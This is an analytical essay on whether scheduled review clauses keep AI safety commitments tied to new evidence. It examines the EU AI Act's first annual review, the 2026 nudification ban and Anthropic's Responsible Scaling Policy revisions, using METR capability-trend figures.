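# Do scheduled review clauses make AI safety commitments track new evidence?

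## What a review clause is and how to judge what it produces

A review clause obliges someone to re-examine a law, standard or policy by a set date or at set intervals. Legislators, standards bodies and companies write such clauses when they expect the facts behind a rule to change. The EU's AI Act, the main European law on artificial intelligence, contains several. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable AI models, have each said they will update their safety policies over time. Review clauses were in use long before these AI policies. The US government adopted an encryption standard called DES in 1977 with a review due every five years, and US agencies have long had to re-examine some of their regulations on a schedule.

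Scheduled reviews are meant to make commitments track new evidence, but it isn't obvious that they do. A company can meet the due date with a new document that leaves every duty unchanged, and a parliament can rewrite a law after a scandal in a year when no review was due. Telling these outcomes apart requires some definitions, a little arithmetic and a fixed set of questions to ask of every revision.

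### Frontier safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on severe risks from its most capable AI models. It sets out which dangers the company will test for, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, what safeguards it will apply, and when it would hold a model back. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish a framework, four more joined them later, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025. Most of this began voluntarily, though California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. All twelve frameworks describe how the company will update them.

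A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has a "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which a model reaches when it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before releasing the model. At the higher "Critical" threshold, it needs safeguards during development too. METR found thresholds of some kind in nine of the twelve frameworks. These thresholds are based on what the company knew when it wrote them, and that knowledge becomes outdated as models acquire dangerous abilities that nobody listed or become so strong that the old tests no longer distinguish between them.

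### Looking, reporting, revising and lapsing

The term "review clause" covers duties that differ greatly in how much they require. The weakest requires someone to examine the rule by a set date but lets them keep the result private. For example, under the European Commission's text of *Article 112*, the AI Act's article on evaluation and review, the Commission must, by 2 August 2028 and every three years after that, evaluate voluntary codes of conduct for AI systems outside the high-risk category. The paragraph that sets this duty does not require the Commission to report its findings.

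A review clause can also require the reviewer to report its findings to other institutions. By 2 August 2029, and every four years after that, the Commission must send the European Parliament and the Council a public report on the Act as a whole. Every year, it must also assess whether two lists need amending: the uses of AI that count as high-risk and the practices that the Act bans. It must submit those findings to Parliament and the Council, but the Act doesn't explicitly require it to publish them.

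Neither design requires anyone to change the text, whereas a duty to revise requires a new text by a set date. Article 112 imposes no such duty. The four-yearly report comes with a proposal for amendment only "where appropriate", and the Commission's general duty to propose changes applies only "if necessary". Parliament and the Council then decide whether to adopt what the Commission proposes. The Commission could therefore meet every deadline in the article for twenty years and leave the Act unchanged without breaking any rule.

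There is a case for requiring a review but not a revision, because a body with a duty to revise must publish a new edition even when it has learned nothing. The easiest way to do that is to make a cosmetic change, which alters wording, layout or names but leaves every duty as it was. A review should instead lead to a substantive change, at least when the evidence has changed. A substantive change alters what someone must do or when they must do it, whether it loosens the duty or tightens it.

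A law or power with a sunset clause lapses on a set date unless someone renews it, so a legislature that does nothing loses the rule, whereas under the other designs it would keep it. This is much harder to ignore than a report. It also lets opponents win by delay, and a safety duty could disappear because a parliament ran out of time, even with no evidence against the duty. The Commission's yearly check under Article 112 also expires, at the end of the period for which the Act delegates certain amending powers to the Commission, but the lists stay in force.

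All four designs schedule reviews by the calendar. A trigger clause instead requires re-examination when an event named in advance occurs, such as a new model or a serious incident. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a similar requirement. Companies that sign it must define tiers of risk, including at least one above any the model has yet reached. Once a model reaches the top tier, the company must define another, whatever the date.

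Trigger clauses are faster than dated reviews when the right event happens. But somebody has to foresee the event, and then somebody (often the company bound by the clause) has to agree that it has occurred. A company can argue for months about whether an incident was "serious". A dated review avoids that dispute because the arrival of a date isn't open to interpretation. It also picks up surprises and evidence that accumulates too gradually for any single item to set off a trigger. The two are better treated as complements, and a framework can contain both.

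### Three explanations for a revision

When a commitment changes, or fails to, there are three rival accounts of why, and they predict different records.

If a review clause works, changes to the commitment should cluster near due dates, and the people making them should cite evidence gathered since the last review. "Evidence" here means findings about what AI systems can do, what harm they have done, or how well safeguards hold up. Some of the changes should be uncomfortable for the people making them, because evidence sometimes supports changes they would rather not make.

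Even when a review clause is a formality, documents appear on time, perhaps with a new version number and a tidier layout, but no duties change. Outsiders therefore can't tell from punctuality whether a clause works, although punctuality is the easiest thing for them to check.

The remaining account is that revisions follow events such as incidents, model launches, competitors' actions or political changes, regardless of the review date. For example, a substantive change might come in the same week as a product launch, two months after one review and ten months before the next.

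Real records will be messier than this, partly because a revision can fall near its due date by chance. If a company revised its framework once a year, timed entirely by its launches, the revision would still land within a month of its due date about one time in six. A single well-timed revision is therefore very weak evidence that the clause did anything, and the judgment should depend more on the evidence the revision cites than on its date.

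The other reason is that an incident is both an event and a piece of evidence. If a model helps someone break into a hospital network and the company tightens its cyber safeguards a month later, the commitment has tracked evidence, but this doesn't show that the review clause worked. To judge a scheduled clause, we need to compare what happened with what would have happened without a scheduled date. A due date could plausibly help indirectly, by keeping in place a team that knows the document and can amend it quickly after an incident. A list of publication dates would not reveal this effect. Detecting it would take evidence from inside the organisation, such as an off-cycle update (a revision or report issued outside the scheduled dates) that draws on work begun for the scheduled review.

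### How long evidence waits

Even a clause that works perfectly works late. Every review has an evidence cut-off, the last date from which it takes evidence into account, and a review lag, the time between that cut-off and publication of the result. Let reviews come every T months and let the lag be L months. A finding that arrives the day before the cut-off waits L months. A finding that arrives the day after has to sit through the whole cycle until the next cut-off, and then through the lag as well. If findings arrive evenly over the cycle, they wait half a cycle on average before anyone takes them up. So:

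average wait = T/2 + L

longest wait = T + L

With an annual review (T = 12) and a six-month lag (L = 6), the average wait is 12 months and the longest is 18. With a report every four years and the same lag, the average wait is 30 months and the longest is 54.

Cutting the lag by a month shortens the wait for every finding by a month, which is twice the average reduction from cutting the interval by a month. If a body with a six-month lag moved from annual to quarterly reviews, its average wait would fall to 7.5 months. If it instead kept annual reviews and published one month after the cut-off, the average wait would be 7 months. Drafters mostly focus on the interval, which is the number they write into the clause.

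The formula can underestimate the delay for two reasons. Evidence about AI tends to cluster around the launch of a new model, so if a big launch falls a week after the cut-off, all of that evidence has the longest wait. The formula also counts only the time until publication. If a review leads to a legislative proposal, the negotiation adds more time, as does any grace period before the new duty applies.

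METR's measure of progress in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, gives a usable unit for how much AI changes in 12 or 18 months. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model would complete with a given reliability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert needs. A model with a two-hour horizon can complete, at that reliability, tasks that take an expert two hours, but it may finish them in minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives three doubling times for the best models' horizons, depending on where the trend line starts. The other columns convert the waits from the annual example into growth in the horizon.

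| Trend starts in | Doubling time | Doublings in 12 months | Doublings in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 | 6.2 |

On the most recent trend, by the time a review comes out, agents can handle tasks about 17 times as long as when the average finding in it was made public, which is about four doublings. In the worst case, the factor is about 70, or about six doublings. On the trend since 2023, the factors are 7 and 18, which are much smaller but still mean that agents are very different from those the reviewers studied.

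There is some reason to doubt these numbers, because they depend on which tasks METR includes. With its older task set, the doubling time was 165 days instead of 131 since 2023, and 109 instead of 89 since 2024. The numbers also cover models released only up to late 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a further METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

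A measure chosen for a scheduled review can become unreliable before the review takes place. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in December 2025, had a horizon of about five hours and twenty minutes. On 8 May 2026, less than five months later, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If reviewers had chosen this measure at the start of an annual cycle, models could have exceeded its reliable range before the cycle was half over.

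Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that multiplying the human time by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty for an AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed part of the 3-to-30-minute range during 2024 and early 2025, which may account for some of the apparent speed in the 89-day figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the variation between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The delay arithmetic uses only the doubling time, which is the more robust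 of the two.

Naam (2026) makes a more basic complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. If Naam is right, four doublings on the benchmark mean much less than four doublings of useful work. This matters less for safety thresholds, because companies judge whether a model has crossed one largely by tests, and METR tracks test performance. But METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the doublings are a fair rough guide to how fast evidence ages for thresholds on hacking or automated AI research, and barely a guide for thresholds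 on biological weapons.

### Five facts about each revision

The same five facts allow a comparison between a European law, a company policy and an encryption standard from the 1970s:

1. The date on which the revision, or the decision to leave things alone, came out.
2. Whether it was scheduled. A review that comes out late still counts as scheduled, and the delay goes on the record.
3. The reason the revising body gave.
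4. The evidence it cited, and whether that evidence is newer than the last review.
5. Whether duties tightened, loosened or stayed the same.

The reason and the evidence are separate items because reasons are easy to give. "To reflect what we have learned" would fit any revision. An outsider can tell whether evidence such as a dated test result or an account of a particular incident came before or after the previous review.

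Answering the last item requires comparing the old and new texts duty by duty, since announcements are a poor guide to what changed. A revision can add a new category of risk in its opening pages and change a "will" to a "may" further down. It is more accurate to record both the tightening and the loosening than to combine them into one overall verdict, which would mostly reflect the preferences of whoever weighed them.

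Suppose a hypothetical company's framework is due for review each June. In March, nine days before launching a model, the company publishes a new version that raises the threshold above which models need outside testing. It gives "operational experience" as the reason and includes no test results. This off-cycle, substantive loosening with no cited evidence fits the account in which events drive change. If the company had made the same change in June and included three months of test results showing that the old threshold covered harmless models, the change would count in favour of the clause.

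It is a mistake to treat change as success or the absence of change as failure, and this example already involves one of those mistakes.

A "no change" result can be correct. If the tests since the last review all suggest that the existing safeguards hold, a reviewer who leaves them alone has followed the evidence. In older US regulation, mandatory reviews mostly ended without changes, while reviews that agencies chose to carry out led to action more often, but that alone doesn't show that the mandatory reviews were perfunctory. An outsider can tell a considered "no change" from a rubber stamp only if the reviewer said what they examined and why it didn't justify changing the duty. If the reviewer said nothing, the outsider should record the result as unexplained. Tolerance for unexplained results should also depend on how fast the field changes. One is unremarkable in a slow field, but several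 in a row on a threshold for hacking ability would be hard to accept if the measured ability had doubled ten times over the same period.

A large change can also mislead, because it may have nothing to do with evidence. A company may rewrite its framework because a new law requires different headings, because a rival released a model without comparable safeguards, or because the people who believed in the old version have left. The new version can still be long, on time and full of citations. So the evidence has to bear on the particular duty that changed. Forty pages of biology test results, for example, don't explain why a company relaxed its cybersecurity rules.

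## The EU AI Act's first annual review and the ban on "nudification" systems

On 20 May 2026 the European Commission published its first annual review of the practices that the AI Act bans and the uses that it treats as high-risk. The Commission found one gap in the bans, which did not cover AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The EU has banned such systems since 2 December 2026. The ban is not a clear success for the review clause, because Parliament and the member states' governments had already agreed on it on 7 May, before the review came out.

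### What the Commission must check and what it can change

Article 5 of the Act bans a short list of practices, such as manipulating people in ways that cause them significant harm. Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, which bring extra duties, in eight areas including employment, education, law enforcement and border control. The yearly check under Article 112 covers both lists, but the Commission has very different powers over them.

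The Commission can change Annex III by delegated act, a legal measure that it adopts itself under a power given by Parliament and the Council. A new use must fall within one of the eight areas and pose at least as great a risk as the uses already on the list. To remove a use, the Commission has to show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it wouldn't lower the overall level of protection. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which either can extend to six. For Article 5, the Commission can only propose a new law, which Parliament and the Council have to negotiate and pass. If a review finds that a ban is missing, adding it therefore takes far more political effort than adding a missing high-risk use.

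The yearly check lasts as long as the Commission's delegated powers, which initially run for five years from 1 August 2024. The powers then renew automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the term ends. This differs from an ordinary sunset clause, under which a rule expires if the legislature does nothing.

The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to report on several larger questions: whether Annex III needs new areas (rather than just new uses within the existing eight), whether transparency duties should cover more systems, and whether supervision works. By then it must also evaluate the AI Office, its own department for overseeing the Act, and consider giving the office more powers and resources. It must assess the Act's enforcement by 2 August 2031.

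### How the Commission looked for gaps

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, so the first annual review was due in August 2025. The European Commission missed that date, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). It published the review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), more than nine months late.

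The Act sets criteria for changing Annex III but not Article 5, so the Commission inferred two criteria for Article 5 from the Act's purpose. A practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights without falling under an existing ban, and other EU law must not already address it. The Commission then gathered evidence from governments, the public and a database of incidents.

The Commission questioned the governments at four meetings on 13 May, 16 May and 5 June 2025. Most of those present at the meeting on prohibited practices saw no need to change Article 5, and nine said the same in writing. Seven wrote that Annex III needed no change. The bans had applied only since 2 February 2025, and the governments repeatedly said they had almost no experience with them.

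The public consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and drew 547 responses, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil society organisations. Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed new bans, and around 20% proposed additions to the high-risk list. The Commission reported that a significant number considered the existing bans sufficient, but it included everyone who left the question blank in that group. Since the consultation was mainly about how to implement the high-risk rules, many respondents may have skipped the question about bans for that reason. The proposals are therefore more informative than the blank answers.

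For incidents, the Commission relied mainly on a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, which uses AI to collect reports mostly from the media. It held 3,791 incidents from 1 January 2024 to 31 May 2025. The Commission sorted them into six categories:

| Category | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the Act, or covered well enough by other EU law | Privacy violations, copyright disputes, military uses | Almost half |
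| Regulated products (Annex I) | Medical devices, self-driving vehicles | About 10% |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | Deepfakes without a watermark | Not stated |
| Hypothetical risks with no harm so far | | Not stated |
| Possibly a matter for the bans (Article 5) | Emotion recognition at work | About 20% |
| Possibly a matter for the high-risk list (Annex III) | Biometric identification by police, border control | About 10% |

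Only the roughly 1,100 incidents in the last two categories were examined more closely. Some clearly fell under an existing ban, and others had too little information to judge. A "considerable number" involved practices that seemed comparably harmful but Article 5 did not clearly cover, and sexual deepfakes were prominent among them.

The Commission considered whether the two closest existing bans covered the deepfakes. One covers manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the other covers the exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation. Neither applies, because both concern systems that influence what someone does. A nudification app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a nude image, which can seriously harm that person without influencing anything they do.

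This part of the review was sound. The incidents gave the Commission a reason to investigate, and the legal analysis explained why the existing text fell short. The weakness is that the Commission didn't report how many of the roughly 750 incidents in the Article 5 category involved sexual images, so the next review will have no figure to compare with. The Commission avoided precise proportions because the OECD monitor publishes only brief summaries.

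### What the Commission left for later

The Commission did not propose to amend either list. It called the sexual deepfakes a "potential regulatory gap" for further analysis and marked many other systems for monitoring.

One of these concerns was companion chatbots and chatbots that offer mental health support. One government asked whether self-help therapy bots should count as high-risk, and respondents to the consultation repeatedly raised the same worry. The Commission answered that the most harmful bots might already be banned, that those marketed as treatment are medical devices, and that those which read emotions are already high-risk. Most of the others fit none of the uses in Annex III, so the Commission planned to watch them closely "in the coming years". None of Annex III's eight areas is obviously about mental health, so covering these bots might require a new area instead of a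 new use. The Commission cannot add an area by delegated act, and it has no duty to consider whether one is needed before August 2028.

The Commission also put political disinformation on the monitoring list, although it had found a significant number of incidents. It added AI-assisted scams, addictive design, debt collection, emotion recognition in migration control, and decisions on firearms licences. One government had suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or spread malware, but the Commission considered existing cybersecurity law sufficient for now.

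The Commission's general reason was that the rules were too new to assess. It wrote that a more substantive evaluation of Article 5 would become possible only once the bans had applied for at least a year, but by the time it published the report, they had already applied for more than fifteen months. The reason did fit the evidence, which the Commission had collected in the bans' first six months. A better version of the argument was that nobody could enforce the bans until 2 August 2026.

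Lack of enforcement experience is a better excuse for inaction on some questions than on others. Article 5 covers a scam only if it causes "significant" financial harm, and it is reasonable to wait to see how national authorities interpret that word. But researchers don't need the AI Act to be enforced to study whether companion chatbots harm their users. The Commission had also found the gap on deepfakes before any authority could enforce the bans.

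### Evidence a year old

The incident data ended on 31 May 2025 and the report came out on 20 May 2026, which makes a review lag of 354 days, or 11.6 months. Measured from the close of the consultation, the lag was about ten months. With yearly checks and the longer figure:

average wait = 12/2 + 11.6 = 17.6 months

longest wait = 12 + 11.6 = 23.6 months

The first round was slower still, because the data covered 17 months instead of 12. The Commission published its assessment about 20 months after the average incident, and more than 28 months after an incident on the first day of 2024. If the Commission had used the same data and published in August 2025, as the Act required, the lag would have been about two months. With that lag, the average wait in a normal yearly cycle would be about eight months.

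Some of the monitored items become outdated faster than others. The malware suggestion was made in the spring 2025 consultation. If METR's trend since 2023 held, the length of task that AI agents can complete doubled nearly three times between then and the Commission's answer. Tenant screening and debt collection probably changed much less over that period.

The most important incident for this case happened about seven months after the first review's data ended. In the first days of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, were generating sexualised images of women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that they made three million in less than two weeks (DutchNews, *EU parliament calls for ban on AI nudity-generating apps*, 2026). If the second review follows the same timetable as the first, its data will end in May 2026 and the Commission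 will publish its analysis of the Grok images in May 2027. Parliament and the Council had a ban in force about eleven months after the scandal, slightly less time than the Commission took to publish its first review after the data ended.

### How the ban got into the Digital Omnibus

The ban is part of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The Commission proposed this law on 19 November 2025 for a different purpose, to simplify the AI Act and delay its high-risk rules. The duties for high-risk uses in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission wanted them to start once technical standards were available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. Parliament and the Council instead set fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They also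 softened the duty to train staff in AI, so companies must now support AI literacy but needn't guarantee a particular level.

The Commission's proposal contained no ban on nudification. On 8 January 2026, MEPs from the liberal Renew group wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen about Grok, and one of them, Veronika Cifrová Ostrihoňová, called for a ban on "nudifiers" (Rolland-Calligaro, 2026, *Grok's AI porn must stop*). A week later, 57 MEPs from the centre-right to the far left asked the Commission to ban nudifiers under the AI Act. According to CADE's *EU lawmakers urge ban on AI nudification apps after Grok controversy*, the Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak led that initiative and argued that enforcement after harm has occurred was not enough.

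Van Sparrentak's target was the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which was also the first law the Commission used. On 26 January, the Commission opened an investigation of X under that law (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). At a parliamentary hearing the same day, a Commission official explained that the law regulates how platforms manage risk, not individual images. The official thought that whether the EU had banned nudification apps outright was perhaps a matter for the AI Act.

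Spain's government also proposed a ban in January, with French support. La Moncloa's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026) presents the result as a Spanish success and gives the Grok images as the government's reason for acting. *AI 'nudifier ban' will protect women and children in EU* (Greens/EFA, 2026) traces the ban in Parliament's text to the Greens' own initiative, while *Renew delivers nudification ban and simplified AI Rules* (Petre, 2026) credits Renew. MEPs and governments seem to have pushed for the ban in parallel. None of these accounts credits the annual review, and those from Spain and Renew both point to recent scandals.

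The lead MEPs' first draft of Parliament's position did not include a ban on nudification systems, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, was not convinced that the EU needed an explicit ban. In a written answer described in Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*, Virkkunen pointed to existing laws, starting with the Digital Services Act.

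By March, both sides of the negotiation had taken up the idea of a ban. The Council, which represents the governments, included one in the position it reached on 13 March, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Council adopted general approach on proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Parliament's committees followed on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, and the full Parliament on 26 March by 569 to 45. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament gave final approval on 16 June and the Council on 29 June.

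A company may not put a system on the EU market if the system's intended purpose is to produce such material. It also may not do so if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material out of the system without significant technical changes, and the company has no adequate safeguards to prevent it. This second condition extends the ban well beyond apps built for undressing people, to general chatbots such as Grok. People and organisations that use AI systems break the law only if they use one for the purpose of making the material.

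Enforcement of the ban is less certain. Shortly before it took effect, 81 MEPs warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

### Did the review contribute?

The annual review and the Omnibus produced three results, which come out very differently on the five facts:

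| | Annual review | Nudification ban | Delay of high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 20 May 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 8 July 2026 |
| Scheduled | Yes, but nine months late | No | No |
| Reason given | Rules too new, apart from one potential gap | Spread of systems that make this material | Standards and national authorities not ready |
| Evidence cited | Incidents up to May 2025 | Widespread use since 2024, without data | Nothing on AI's abilities or harms |
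| Duties | Unchanged | Tightened | Loosened |

The delay loosened the Act outside its review schedule, for administrative and economic reasons. Parliament and the Council justified it by the state of preparations, and they may well have been right that companies could not comply with rules whose standards didn't exist. But no review under Article 112 recommended the delay, and it did not rest on any finding that high-risk systems had become safer.

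The ban is harder to assess, because there is a reasonable case that the review contributed to it. The Commission's incident data predates the Grok controversy by seven months, and respondents to the consultation had complained about AI-generated nude images in the summer of 2025. The Commission also shared its conclusion before it published the report. *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (The Irish Times, 2026) quotes a March 2026 reply in which the Commission told MEPs that it had examined whether the Act's bans covered such systems "and concluded that they would not". *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports a similar letter to the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky on 11 March, two days before the Council reached its position and a week before the committees voted.

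Parliament and the Council invoked the review clause in recital 10 of the Omnibus (recitals are the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law). They recalled that Article 112 keeps the list of bans under review, then cited developments since the Act's adoption to justify the new ban.

However, the politicians who wanted the ban had asked for it in January, and the Commission wrote its letters in answer to questions MEPs asked after the Grok scandal. Without those questions, the Commission might well not have disclosed its conclusion until 20 May. Recital 10 mentions the article but not the report. When the report appeared, the Commission was still calling for further analysis of a gap that legislators had agreed two weeks earlier to close.

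The strongest evidence is that governments changed their minds. Most of the governments consulted for the review in May 2025 saw no need for any new ban, but ten months later the Council wanted one. In the meantime Grok had produced millions of images, and the review had published no findings. Andrews's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps* quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, recalling that governments had considered bans "almost toxic" and that it would have taken "a massive cross-country scandal" to make them consider going so far.

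The scandal may also have influenced the review's finding. The incidents are from before the scandal, but the Commission finished writing afterwards, and its report refers to documents from as late as November 2025. A draft from the previous autumn might also have singled out sexual deepfakes, or it might have put them on the monitoring list with scams and disinformation. Only the Commission's internal drafts could settle this.

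The ban did follow evidence of harm, the three million images, but that evidence reached legislators through a scandal rather than the scheduled review. The review probably helped by removing a legal doubt. The ban would very likely have passed without it, and the review alone probably wouldn't have produced a ban in 2026. Luck also played a part, because Parliament and the Council can't normally start legislation themselves but can amend a Commission proposal, and one to amend the AI Act happened to be under negotiation. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that lawmakers had perceived a "lacuna in the law" and saw the Omnibus as an opportunity to deal with it.

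An on-time review would have tested the clause more fairly. If the Commission had published the same finding in August 2025, three months before it proposed the Omnibus, it would have had to either include a ban in its proposal or leave unaddressed a gap it had just documented. It would have made that choice before the Grok scandal became public.

### Later reviews and the computing threshold

The Omnibus did not change Article 112, but it has made the coming reviews less useful. The Commission cited the lack of experience with the high-risk rules as a reason for not changing Annex III, and Parliament and the Council have now postponed those rules. Three of the five yearly checks in the first delegation period are due before the Annex III duties begin in December 2027, so the Commission can cite the same reason in all three.

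The dates of the larger reviews also did not change. The August 2028 report on supervision and new high-risk areas would have drawn on two years of experience with the Annex III rules under the original timetable, but it will now have eight months. The rules for AI in regulated products start on the day the report is due.

The second annual review was due in August 2026, less than three months after the first one came out. In its first report, the European Commission confirmed that the next review was due in 2026 and promised to publish the findings "once finalised", without naming a month. It is unclear whether the Commission has finished that review. The second report should be easier to judge than the first, because the Commission has already listed the systems it planned to monitor, and readers can check whether it collected any data on them.

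The Act also contains a duty to update with no set date. Under Article 51, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties of testing, security and incident reporting, which it can meet by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Commission must amend the compute threshold by delegated act when necessary to keep up with the state of the art.

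A fixed computation threshold can become too high or too low. Better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computation, so dangerous models may fall below the threshold. As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford to exceed it, and the EU may apply its strictest rules to models far behind the most capable ones. Either development could make an amendment "necessary", but the Act doesn't specify how large a change would be enough.

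In the Omnibus, the first round of changes to the Act, Parliament and the Council left the Article 51 threshold unchanged and confirmed the Commission's power to amend it. The Commission did not assess the threshold in its May 2026 report because the yearly review covers only Article 5 and Annex III. The first scheduled review that must cover the threshold is the general report on the Act, due in August 2029, five years after the Act entered into force.

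## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has revised its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), eight times since first publishing it in September 2023. None of the revisions had a due date, because the policy has no dated review clause for its own text. But earlier versions required Anthropic to test its models at set intervals, and since February 2026 the policy has required it to publish a report on their risks every three to six months. This makes the RSP a case for studying how a framework changes when a company can rewrite it at any time, and whether scheduled risk reports affect its rules.

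### How Anthropic can change the policy

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal post about version 3.0, points out that the policy had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the company's approach as "proportional, iterative, and exportable" and says the update reflects lessons from the past year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) promises to "continually update the RSP as we learn more about AI capabilities and risks", but neither statement sets a date for the next update.

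The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in overseeing the company. Anthropic must log the differences and publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice.

Version 2.1, of March 2025, also had a trigger clause that committed Anthropic to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it moved to a stronger set of safeguards. Anthropic made that move in May 2025. The next version with different thresholds came nine months later, and the changelog records no reconsideration in between. Version 3.4 no longer contains the clause. Anthropic may have reviewed the thresholds privately and found them sound, but outsiders could see only that the thresholds stayed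 the same, without an explanation.

The table applies the five-part test to every version, but leaves out whether the revision was scheduled because none of them were. The reasons and evidence come from the policy's introduction and changelog, Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0, and the web page that lists changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

| Version | In force from | Days since last | Reason given | Evidence cited | Duties |
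|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 Sep 2023 | – | First version | – | New |
| 2.0 | 15 Oct 2024 | 392 | First year's experience, need for flexibility | Anthropic's check of its own compliance | Tightened and loosened |
| 2.1 | 31 Mar 2025 | 167 | To clarify what needs more than ASL-3 safeguards | None | Tightened and loosened |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Insiders add little to the risks in question | None | Loosened |
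| 3.0 | 24 Feb 2026 | 286 | Collective action problem, unclear thresholds, slow regulation | Inconclusive biology tests, a RAND report on security | Safeguards loosened, reporting tightened |
| 3.1 | 2 Apr 2026 | 37 | Readers found two passages unclear | None | One threshold narrowed |
| 3.2 | 29 Apr 2026 | 27 | None | None | Tightened |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | To fit the threat of concern better | None | Tightened and loosened |
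| 3.4 | 8 Jul 2026 | 43 | Threshold hard to define, reports hard to finish at short notice | Experience of using the policy | Mostly loosened |

The gaps between versions are irregular, ranging from 27 to 392 days. Every version changed at least one duty, but Anthropic's own descriptions of the changes can be misleading. On its web page, Anthropic wrote that neither edit in version 3.1 significantly changed the substance of the policy, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to a threshold.

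Anthropic gave a reason for nearly every revision in the table, but it rarely cited a test result or incident that was newer than the previous version and relevant to the duty being changed.

### Version 2.0 and the tests that ran three days late

Until 2026 the policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was stricter and meant mainly to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had to find out how close its models were to the thresholds for stricter safeguards. Under the first version of the policy, it ran a full round of tests whenever "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, had grown fourfold, and otherwise every three months.

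Before issuing version 2.0, Anthropic checked how well it had followed its rules and reported that it had completed its latest tests three days after the three-month interval ended. The delay had let the teams improve their elicitation, the techniques for getting a model to perform at its best in a test. Anthropic responded by doubling the interval to six months.

There was a good argument for lengthening the testing cycle from three months to six, since one thorough test may well be more useful than two rushed ones. Anthropic explained that the three-month cycle had pushed teams into running tests often when they should have been improving them. The same check had also found a more serious problem, that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving these out makes a model look weaker than it is.

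But an overrun of three days is very weak evidence for adding three months to the interval. It concerned the testing teams' workload, while the interval should also depend on how quickly the models change, and Anthropic published nothing on that. According to METR's trend since 2023, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete grows about 1.6-fold in three months and 2.6-fold in six. METR hadn't published those figures in October 2024, but Anthropic had its own test results. The damage was limited because the fourfold-compute rule stayed, so a big new training run would still trigger a round of tests. The longer interval mattered for models that Anthropic improved after their main training.

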